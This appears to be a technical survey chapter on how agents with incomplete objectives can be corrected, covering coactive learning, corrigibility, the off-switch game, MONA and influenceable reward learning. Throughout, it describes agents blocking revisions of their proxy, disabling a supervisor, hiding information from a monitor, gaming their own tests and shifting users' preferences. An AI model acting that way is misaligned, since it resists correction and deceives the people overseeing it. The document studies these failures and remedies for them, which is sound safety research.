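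Regret measured only against the options still available would leave out this loss, because the agent's later choices are the best of those options. To count the loss, one has to compare the agent with a policy that acted differently from the beginning, a standard known as policy regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adopt this standard for environments with several states and give a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. The bound allows roughly one mistake per state, which is enough only if mistakes are reversible. Suppose one of two actions earns 1 per round and the other leads to a dead end where every reward is 0. The person already knows which action is safe, so f(T) is 0 and the bound is 2. The agent must make its first choice before seeing the person act, and if it guesses wrong, it loses T.

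The information arrives after the damage, so a better update rule would not help. The human could instead correct each proposal before it takes effect. The round then ends with the correction ȳ_t, which falls short of the best option by at most (1 − α) times the proposal's regret, plus the error. In the second round of the recommender run, this would have left diversity and well-being at 2 instead of 0. But reviewing proposals in advance requires the human to foresee lasting effects, while a user who clicks on search results only has to react to what is on the screen.

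## Attributes the overseer cannot yet name

Corrections teach an agent how to weight the features on its list, but they do not add features to the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also starts from a known list, the L attributes from which the principal picks J. In practice, an attribute can be missing from an objective for three different reasons:

- *Cost*: the principal knows about the attribute and could measure it, but including it takes too much effort.
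- *Measurement*: the principal knows about the attribute, but nobody can measure it.
- *Unawareness*: the attribute matters to the principal, who has not thought of it.

Choosing J attributes from L works only in the first case, because the principal must know and measure every attribute to rank sensitivities. A principal who cannot measure well-being can still look for new information about it. Designers who have never considered how their recommender affects the community have no reason to look, and comparing ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B) and diversity (C) will not show them that well-being (D) is missing.

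### Asking why

People often discover what they want while looking at concrete options. Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017), in *Coactive Critiquing*, therefore extend coactive learning so that the list of features can grow. The agent still proposes an option and the human still improves it, but two steps now come before the usual update of the weights:

1. The agent checks whether any weights on the listed features would rank every correction so far above the proposal it replaced.
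2. If no weights would, the agent asks why the human prefers the latest correction. It adds the answer to the list as a new feature with a weight of zero.

A person planning a trip to New York might replace Central Park with the Museum of Modern Art and explain that they prefer indoor activities in winter. This explanation becomes a new feature, which records whether a trip takes place in winter and includes an indoor activity. Teso and colleagues assume that some interface can translate such remarks into features, and that the human can name at least one criterion that accounts for much of the difference between the two options.

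In the recommender example, suppose the list contains only A, B and C, each with a weight of 1, and the human always corrects the proposal to (5, 5, 5, 5). The agent may pick any feasible state in each round, and it leaves D at 0 as long as its score does not depend on D.

| Round | Proposed A, B and C (each) | Proposed D | True utility | New weights on A, B and C | New weight on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
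| 1 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.32 | 0.23 | not listed |
| 2 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.32 | −0.55 | not listed |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.45 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.84 | 5.44 | 19.97 | | |

The first two corrections lower A, B and C by 0.77 each, which negative weights would explain. The weights then turn negative, and the third proposal contains nothing. The third correction raises A, B and C by 5 each, and no single set of weights can score both this change and the earlier ones as improvements. The agent asks why, the human names well-being, and the next proposal is nearly optimal.

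A single correction rarely reveals that a feature is missing. If the correction changes any listed feature, some weights on the listed features will always fit it, such as weights equal to the changes themselves. The agent in this example therefore has to make a very bad proposal before it asks.

The rule also relies on consistent corrections. If the human makes mistakes, there may be no weights that fit every correction, even with a complete list of features, and the agent could ask in every round. Teso and colleagues did not see this in their simulations. They also tried a more elaborate rule that estimated whether noise or a missing feature was the cause, but it did no better.

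### Regret with missing features

The regret bound for coactive learning needs one extra term, η_t, for the part of the human's improvement in round t that comes from features still missing from the list:

η_t = Σ w\*_i × (φ_i(ȳ_t) − φ_i(y_t))

The sum covers only the missing features. In round 1 of the example, the correction improves utility by 2.68. The listed features fall by 2.32 in total and well-being rises by 5, so η is 5. With this term, Teso and colleagues prove that

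average regret ≤ 2R‖w\*‖/(α√T) + (1/(αT)) × Σ (ξ_t + η_t)

The first step of the original proof, which bounds the length of the weight vector, still works. A new feature enters with a weight of zero, so the agent's proposal still has the highest score, and a shorter list cannot make the feature vectors longer. In the second step, an update now raises w · w\* only by the part of the improvement that the listed features capture, which is U(ȳ_t) − U(y_t) − η_t. The human's improvements therefore total at most 2R‖w\*‖√T plus the sum of the η_t, and dividing by αT adds the term (Σ η_t)/(αT) to the original bound.

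A persistent η therefore acts like a persistent error in the corrections. With an α of 0.5, an average η of 0.05 adds 0.1 to the bound, however long the human waits. If η is 0.05 for the first 100 rounds and then falls to zero because the human names the last missing feature, η's contribution to the bound shrinks from 0.1 at round 100 to 0.001 at round 10,000.

The theorem does not guarantee that the human will name the missing features. That depends on when the agent asks and how well the human answers. But η can stay positive without a lasting loss. If well-being always equalled diversity, for example, doubling the weight on diversity would account for both, and the agent could learn to choose perfectly.

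### Tests with simulated users

Teso and colleagues first tested the method on a 100-by-100 grid covered by 50 random rectangles. Each of 20 simulated users preferred to be inside some rectangles and outside others. The users made the smallest change that seemed to improve a proposal, with some noise. When the agent asked why, they were more likely to name features that contributed more to the improvement.

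Ordinary coactive learning with all 50 features reached zero median loss after 11 rounds. Coactive Critiquing started with two features and reached zero after 41 rounds, when it had about 30. It overtook ordinary coactive learning with a fixed 80% of the features after 18 rounds, when it had only 14. None of the versions with a fixed, incomplete list reached zero. Asking questions only after a contradiction required fewer questions than asking in every round or in a random 75% of rounds, and produced losses between those of the two.

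The second task was planning a ten-step trip around cities in the Italian region of Trentino. The agent began with 25 features, such as the time spent in each city, and could acquire 92 more, such as total cost. After about 50 rounds, it performed roughly as well as coactive learning with 60% of all features, although it used far fewer. Coactive learning with 60% or more of the features learned faster.

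These results show that an agent can collect the important reasons without asking for all of them. The simulated users knew every feature from the start, so the simulations did not test whether an agent can help someone discover a new reason.

### Detecting a correction that no known feature explains

A physical correction can reveal an omission sooner, because pushing a robot takes effort. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate how well a robot's known features explain each push:

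β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the dimension of the push, and λ is how much the person minds the effort. Suppose the robot knows only about its distance from the table. A push straight down changes that distance efficiently, so β is high. A push that is mostly sideways but also lowers the arm a little is inefficient, so β is low. This suggests that the person wanted something else, so the robot hardly changes its weights.

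In a study with 12 participants, Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that takes every correction at face value. When people corrected a feature that the robot lacked, the new method produced significantly lower regret, and participants noticed less unintended learning. When the robot knew the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. The method protects the existing weights from misleading corrections, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

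Detection can fail when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. In another test, people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, a feature the robot lacked. The robot had low confidence in every explanation when the arm started from one position, but when it started from another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of possible objectives makes such mistakes more likely, because almost any single input will fit some objective in the set. Low confidence may also mean that the robot's model of human behaviour is wrong, rather than that a feature is missing.

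### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that has detected an omission in its objective must still learn the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has the robot ask for *feature traces*. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to one where it is weak. A neural network then learns a function of the robot's surroundings that decreases along every trace, with similar values across the starting points and similar values across the end points. A trace with 39 positions, the average in the main experiment, gives 741 ordered pairs of training data. The new feature starts with a weight of zero, as in Coactive Critiquing, and the original correction then sets its weight.

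On three tasks with a real robot arm, this method produced more accurate rewards than learning from complete demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, also taught three features in a simulator, and their accuracy was much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. But the researchers had told them which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify a missing feature themselves. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

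*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) applies the same technique without requiring a correction first. A person teaches each feature separately and then teaches how to combine them, so they must know all the features beforehand.

Traces can also be ambiguous. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, instead let the person move the objects while the robot repeats the same motion. In their test with a cup and a laptop, no model learned from the robot's movements that only the laptop mattered. When the traces came from moving the laptop instead, one of the models learned the right feature. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The new models could learn this only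 because the data already recorded whether the cup was open. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested the method with users.

### Known attributes that people neglect

People also fail to convey things they know, because they cannot attend to everything at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models a feature's influence on a demonstration as the product of its weight and the attention the person pays to it. If the product is zero, the demonstrations cannot show whether the person does not care about the feature or did not attend to it.

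Their robot looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, says which ones it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, naming the neglected feature raised the learned reward by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of rewards. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and first showing people the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The effects are small, and in this study the robot always named the right feature, which is not guaranteed in practice.

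In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) ask people to choose between two movements instead of demonstrating again. They treat the weights of the neglected features as unknown, so the robot picks questions that reveal them. In simulation, the learned reward after five questions was on average 13.0% higher than with the standard method, and at most 30.8% higher in any setting. In a study with 12 participants, better-targeted questions and naming the neglected feature each helped, and the combination helped most. However, when only one feature had been neglected in the simulations, directing attention to it for too long made the results worse, because the answers no longer helped the robot learn how to balance it against the other features.

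Both methods need a list of candidate features, and in the experiments a language model picked the relevant ones from such a list. A language model might also suggest attributes the designers have overlooked, but the experiments did not test that.

Assistants can also ask before they act. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to ask questions before writing the instructions for an image. They removed some details from image descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, training raised the share of removed details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so the gain came from asking.

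The researchers then asked 76 people to reproduce pictures with the help of both models. The trained model led to closer matches even though people answered fewer of its questions, 2.81 per picture compared with 4.90 for the other model. Participants had left useful details out of their requests even though they could see the picture throughout. The result is encouraging for attributes that people recognize when somebody mentions them. But participants could find the answer to every question in the picture, and Pranav and colleagues note that people who delegate real tasks may have uncertain or changing preferences.

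### Unforeseen contingencies

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that a contract need not be worse because nobody can describe in advance what might happen, provided the parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs. The contract can refer to those payoffs, and the parties can fill in the physical details once they know them.

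This irrelevance theorem has further conditions. One is that when two states give everyone the same payoffs, their relative likelihood must not reveal anything about earlier actions that a court cannot verify. Maskin and Tirole find that most models of incomplete contracts meet the conditions, but they also give examples in which the conditions fail and the inability to describe contingencies matters.

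A principal who revises an objective need not be completely unaware of what it omits. The recommender's designers might suspect that their list lacks something important without knowing what it is. Even that suspicion would be a reason to keep rounds short and avoid irreversible changes.

Filling in the details later is harder to apply to the recommender. In Maskin's model in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, both parties know all the benefits and costs by the time they trade, even though no court can verify them. But the recommender's designers may never learn that the community has deteriorated.

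A principal who discovers a new possibility must fit it into their existing beliefs. Karni and Vierø's theory of growing awareness, known as reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities unchanged. Suppose the principal had given two outcomes probabilities of 60% and 40%, and now gives a newly discovered third outcome 20%. The first two become 48% and 32%, which preserves their ratio of three to two. The theory does not determine how much probability the new outcome should get, so it offers little help in judging how much an unknown attribute might matter.

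### When an omission becomes noticeable

A principal who has not thought of an attribute can add it only after an outcome or a clarifying question reveals that it is missing. A question can do this earlier, but someone has to think of it, and the principal has to recognize the answer. In the recommender example, the human objected to the first proposal, but well-being entered the objective only in round 3. By then the agent had reduced well-being to zero, so if the loss were permanent, completing the list of attributes would be too late.

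## Agents that anticipate the next revision

Even a principal who can name every attribute needs an agent that allows the next revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ensure this by assuming that the agent is myopic and plans as if its current proxy will last forever.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance", because the agent behaves as if its software will never be changed. Such an agent has no reason to resist a revision or to keep revision possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a separate requirement that the agent not hinder the human's ability to adjust the proxy. Their model cannot express this requirement, since a state lists only the L attributes and not whether the human can still make changes.

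### Two rounds with a longer view

Suppose the agent in the recommender example instead maximizes its total score over two rounds, where its score after each round is still its first proxy, ad revenue plus engagement quality (A + B). At its ordinary pace, it raises A and B from 2 to 5 each in the first round and lowers diversity (C) and well-being (D) by equal amounts. The designers then find all four attributes at 5 and send OFF, so the agent scores 10 in each round.

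The agent can do better in two ways. It can move at full speed and raise A and B to 7.07 before the designers look. It can also spend 10 of the budget's 100 units on blocking the revision, for instance by tying the ranking to advertising contracts that nobody can cancel. The table assumes that designers who can still revise always get the attributes balanced by the end of round 2.

| What the agent does in round 1 | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 | Total score | True utility after each round |
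|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20, then 20 |
| Ordinary pace, blocks revision | 10 | 13.42 | 23.42 | 18.94, then 13.42 |
| Full speed | 14.14 | 10 | 24.14 | 14.14, then 20 |
| Full speed, blocks revision | 13.42 | 13.42 | 26.83 | 13.42, then 13.42 |

The agent benefits from moving at full speed even if the designers repair all the damage, because it keeps its score from round 1. Moving at full speed also passes the efficiency test, since every resource goes to A and B. A myopic agent in the original model has no preference between a fast path and a slow one, but this agent has a reason to move faster than the designers can respond.

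At the ordinary pace, blocking a revision benefits the agent as long as it takes less than half the budget. The agent can do this without making revision impossible. After a round at full speed, the designers would gain 5.86 by restoring the balance, so they would leave the proxy alone if they would lose more than that by changing it.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a small simulated world where an agent can end its supervisor's interruptions by disabling her. Disabling her benefits the agent when the reward for care is less than about 0.82 times the agent's own reward. When its own reward was high, the agent frequently disabled her in all five runs of each version in which she stopped it, but almost never in the versions in which she corrected it.

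Anticipation can change an agent's choices even when the agent cannot block what it anticipates. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user ends a conversation when their accumulated satisfaction reaches zero. Satisfaction is at 10, and the assistant has one answer left. A moderate answer adds 7 on average and a very detailed one adds 4.5, because the detailed answer has a 5% chance of reducing satisfaction by 100. But the user leaves at zero, so the assistant can lose at most 10. It therefore values the moderate answer at 8 and the detailed one at 9, and gives the detailed one.

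Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, cites evidence that some current language models already resist changes to their goals.

### The ratchet effect

Economists know a version of this problem in which agents slow down instead of speeding up. In planned economies, a factory that beat its target could expect a higher target the next year, so its managers had a reason to hold back output. Weitzman analysed this in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target, and the planner adds a fraction λ of any excess to the next target. An extra unit earns b now but makes later bonuses harder to earn. If the manager discounts the future at a rate r per year, the unit is worth only

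b × r / (r + λ)

If the discount rate is 10% and half of any excess is added to the next target, the manager's effective incentive is a sixth of the stated bonus. A manager who ignored future targets, for example because they planned to leave after this year, would respond to the full bonus.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who cannot commit to future incentives and revises them as output reveals how productive the firm is. If the planner could promise to ignore this year's output when revising, the firm would have no reason to hold output back. A principal with an incomplete objective cannot sensibly make that promise, because the purpose of revising is to learn from results.

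The recommender's designers create a similar incentive when they drop plentiful attributes from the proxy. An agent could keep the proxy A + B for many rounds by holding A and B just low enough that they remain the most sensitive attributes.

### Rewarding one step at a time

If the principal cannot promise to ignore results, the remaining option is to change what the agent wants. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to care only about the reward for its present action. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an action a in state s earns only

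r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent learns long-term plans only if the overseer can see their point.

A MONA agent is more strictly myopic than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent, which plans for an endless future under the current proxy. Farquhar and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and the two current rewards, but not any later state or reward. It therefore gains nothing from obstructing a later revision, though it may still gain from misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

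Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards:

- *Coding*: a language model wrote tests and then a program, which it was rewarded for getting past its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. MONA produced lower measured rewards but better programs, according to separate high-quality tests.
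- *Loans*: a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.
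- *Boxes*: an agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the episode. Agents that planned far ahead used a box to block the camera and then collected the reward twice. The fully myopic agent did not.

In each case, an early action benefits the agent only through its effect on a later reward, as blocking a revision does. But the agent's objective stayed the same between steps, so the experiments support the remedy only indirectly.

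The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen model completed the loan task, the trained model learned to steer the frozen one and used nationality again. A principal can still revise the proxy after seeing results, as long as the new proxy doesn't change the reward for actions already taken.

In the two-round example, an agent that counts only round 1 scores 14.14 at full speed if it allows the revision and 13.42 if it blocks it, so it doesn't block. But it still prefers full speed to the ordinary pace, which scores 10. Myopic rewards therefore remove the agent's motive to block a revision, but it still has a motive to go too far before the revision happens. The designers could withhold approval from moves that take A and B past 5, but they would need to know in advance where the exchange stops being worthwhile.

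MONA can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players before they recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures people could still detect and correct.

### Compensating the agent

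Armstrong proposed another remedy, utility indifference, in 2010. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) explains that an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing. The same idea can apply to revision. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the recommender's agent expects a score of 14.14 in round 2 if the proxy stays the same, and 10 if the designers stop it. Compensating the agent for the difference of 4.14 raises its total at the ordinary pace from 20 to 24.14. Blocking the revision yields only 23.42, so blocking no longer benefits the agent.

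Carey shows that this result is brittle, because it depends on the assumption that resistance uses up resources. An agent might instead gain resources by dismantling its off switch and reusing the parts. If dismantling the revision channel freed one unit of the budget, the recommender's agent could score 14.21 in round 2. Its total would be 24.21, slightly more than with compensation.

Adjusting the reward for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is too high, the agent shuts down when nothing is wrong. If it exactly equals the reward for the best alternative, the agent's choice is undefined. Designers could tell the agent to defer to the human whenever it is indifferent, but it would then always defer, and they would lose the benefit of delegating.

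Hudson combines indifference with myopia in three steps:

1. The agent gets a free option to refuse any update, so it has no reason to pay for another way of preventing one.
2. Its reward for an action becomes the long-term value it predicts for that action under the original goal, assuming that it refuses updates. It receives this reward at once and cares about nothing later.
3. It receives a small bonus δ for accepting updates.

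If Q(a, refuse) is the predicted value of action a with a refusal, the new rewards are

R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse)

R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ

The agent acts as if it could keep its goal, then accepts the update anyway. In the recommender, the ordinary pace has a predicted value of 24.14 without an obstacle and 23.42 with one, so the agent builds no obstacle. Hudson proves that the method works for every goal that doesn't place value on which goal the agent has. The method doesn't reduce performance up to the first update, provided that the same actions have the same effects whichever goal the agent has. In experiments, it made agents accept updates in grid worlds. A version that only changed a language model's instructions greatly reduced how often the model disguised its reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

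The method shares two weaknesses with simpler remedies. Dismantling the revision channel for a gain still scores 24.21, and Hudson acknowledges that designers must attach at least a small penalty to interfering with the channel. The agent also still prefers full speed, which now scores 28.28, so the method, like the other remedies for resistance, needs a separate limit on how far the agent can move in a round.

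### Ranking obedience above the task

Some of these difficulties may be unavoidable for an agent with a single reward. In 2015, Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria for a *corrigible* agent, one that accepts correction. It should shut down when asked, neither prevent people from pressing the shutdown button nor cause them to press it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its goal. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that, under conditions that seem innocuous, agents will often try to prevent the button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

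In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria in every environment where the agent earns nothing after shutdown, tampering with the reward earns more than any honest action, and some outcomes people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward.

Nayebi's alternative scores the agent on five things, in order of priority: waiting for the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects or doing the task can make up for failing to wait. In a single decision, the best policy is therefore always to wait for the human's response. This result is close to assuming its conclusion, since the top score directly rewards waiting.

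A second, more informative theorem shows that the agent's probability of failing in a single decision grows at most in proportion to its errors in learning the scores and in planning. Nayebi extends the analysis to longer tasks, but also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will remain corrigible after somebody has tampered with it.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

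An agent might also accept correction because it expects to learn from it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what that is. It can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

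Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A rational human allows exactly the actions with U ≥ 0. By Theorem 1, Δ is then never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Being switched off is useful to this robot because it prevents a harmful action.

When people make mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against theirs. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 says that waiting is best exactly when

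σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × Pr(correction)

The slope π′(U) measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's value. A correction is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot is therefore more likely to defer when it is uncertain and the human's choices are informative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

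*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the limits with an assistant that can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. In the example, all utilities in a given range are equally likely, and Alice's answer is misleading with some small probability. Neth calculates the 1.2% in the table below, and the same method gives the other error rates and the last row.

| Possible utility of the hotel | Value of booking at once | Value of asking, if Alice makes no errors | Error rate above which the assistant stops asking |
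|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

The more confident the agent is, the fewer errors it tolerates. This is a serious problem for repeated revision, because every successful correction should make the agent more confident. Designers could keep it artificially unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many options.

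Neth accepts that it can sometimes be reasonable for an assistant with good reasons for its confidence to overrule a mistaken user, if the assistant started with sensible beliefs. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard.

Neth also doubts that AI agents will always value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should doubt that it will always update correctly. Even an agent that values learning may not defer. If Alice's error rate is 2%, the confident assistant in the second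 row loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

Carey's main objection concerns errors in the agent's own reward function. In one example, the agent has a 10% chance of a sign error that assigns a large reward to an outcome where the human may lose 50. The human's preferences make this error harmful in half of those cases, so the expected loss is 2.5, more than the 2 that the human can gain at best. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty reward function gives the agent no reason to obey it. Hard-coding obedience raises the human's expected utility to 0.9, but only until the agent finds a way to avoid the situation in which the human can order a shutdown. Carey therefore favours a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

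Even a human who acts perfectly may also be unable to correct the agent's beliefs through actions alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another goal, the agent's confidence in the true goal after seeing such an action stays below a fixed limit.

### When the agent can choose what it learns

The robot in the off-switch game learns about a utility function that it cannot change. Revision of a proxy may not have this property. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that pursue a reward while still learning what it is. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child's influence depends on what the parents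 would say:

- *Riggable*: the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, so the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask.
- *Unriggable but influenceable*: each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Asking either gives the same odds, but the result may still depend on whom the child asks.
- *Uninfluenceable*: the parents always agree, so asking only reveals something already settled.

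A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if each possible environment μ fixes the probability of every reward function R, so that after a history h

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum covers all environments, so the agent's actions can change what it knows about its environment but not which reward is right in that environment. Independent parents don't meet this condition. In an environment where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, asking her would make the banker reward certain, and asking him would rule it out.

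Unriggability alone does not prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. The odds of being rewarded for a white win remain one half, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

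Riggable processes can also make an agent sacrifice reward under every goal it might adopt. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, the child still asks her, because it ends with 9 as a banker rather than the 1 it would get as a doctor after asking the father. Yet for either career, asking the mother gives less reward than asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process is equivalent in expectation to an uninfluenceable one.

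Their remedy is to have the agent pursue the reward it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They tested this in a grid world where the mother's answer counted as correct and each step cost 0.1:

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner's own estimate | Ordinary learner's true reward | Reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
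| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided both parents, because either would have given it the less rewarding goal. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer.

By these definitions, the revision rule in Proposition 4 is riggable, because the principal chooses each proxy according to the current sensitivities, which depend on what the agent has done. The riggability is harmless in the model only because the agent ignores future proxies.

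The remedy works poorly for the recommender. If nobody had switched the agent on, ad revenue and engagement quality would still be scarce, and the designers would still choose A + B. An agent that pursued this hypothetical choice would reduce utility to 14.14, no matter how often the designers changed the actual proxy.

The agent could instead treat each proxy as evidence about one fixed true utility, which would make the learning process uninfluenceable. But it would then need an accurate model of how the designers choose proxies, so Carey's objection about errors in the agent's model would apply again. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that avoiding this requires settling a great deal in advance. A principal who could settle that much would have less need to revise the objective.

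## Agents that change what the overseer wants

The guarantees for revision assume that states are compared by one true utility function, which stays fixed while the agent works. But a recommender changes the community around it, and designers who live with those changes may come to want different things. Even a myopic agent can, without planning to, shift the standard by which the principal judges the next round.

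### A weight that falls with well-being

Suppose the recommender's designers observe every attribute but get used to what they see. They still give ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B) and content diversity (C) a weight of 1 each, but their weight on community well-being (D) depends on its current level:

w = D²/46

At the start D² is 46, so w is 1. The designers update w before each round and then follow the rule from Proposition 4, which here always gives the proxy A + B. As in the hidden-attribute example, the agent is efficient and takes resources from well-being first.

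| Round | A and B (each) at the end | C at the end | D at the end | Weight on D in this round | Utility by that weight, before and after | Utility by the original weight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.78 | 6 | 1 | 17.56, then 18.78 | 18.78 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.78 | 4.69 | 0.78 | 17.48, then 18.45 | 19.47 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.78 | 2 | 0.48 | 17.03, then 17.74 | 18.78 |
| 4 | 5.20 | 6.78 | 0 | 0.09 | 16.96, then 17.17 | 17.17 |
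| 5 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 0 | 17.17, then 17.32 | 17.32 |

Every round is an improvement by the weights the designers hold at the time. By their original weights, the final state is worth less than the 17.56 they started with, as it was when well-being was hidden. They don't regret this, because by then they give well-being no weight, and the final state is the best one possible by their new weights.

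The losses occur when the weight changes between rounds, so adding up the gains within rounds leaves them out. After round 1, the same state is worth 18.78 by the old weight and 17.48 by the new one. The five rounds add 3.27 in total, but the changes of weight between them remove 3.51. The convergence proof for Proposition 5 fails for the same reason. It requires a utility that never falls from one round to the next, and no single utility function meets that requirement here.

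Shorter rounds would not help, because the sensitivity that should prompt a revision falls along with well-being. With the falling weight, the sensitivity is w/(2D), or D/92, which drops from 0.074 to 0.022 as well-being falls to 2. With a fixed weight, it would climb to 0.25 over the same decline, and the designers would add well-being to the proxy.

### Reward functions that the agent can move

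Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of this problem. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action can change both the world and the person:

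T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

This is the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob assigns a value of 10 to each step in which the system does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him the content. Seeing the content once makes him a believer, who values seeing it at 100 and not seeing it at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In that state, he wants the system never to show him the content, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he wants the system always to show it. No policy is best under both evaluations, so the designer must decide which one to use.

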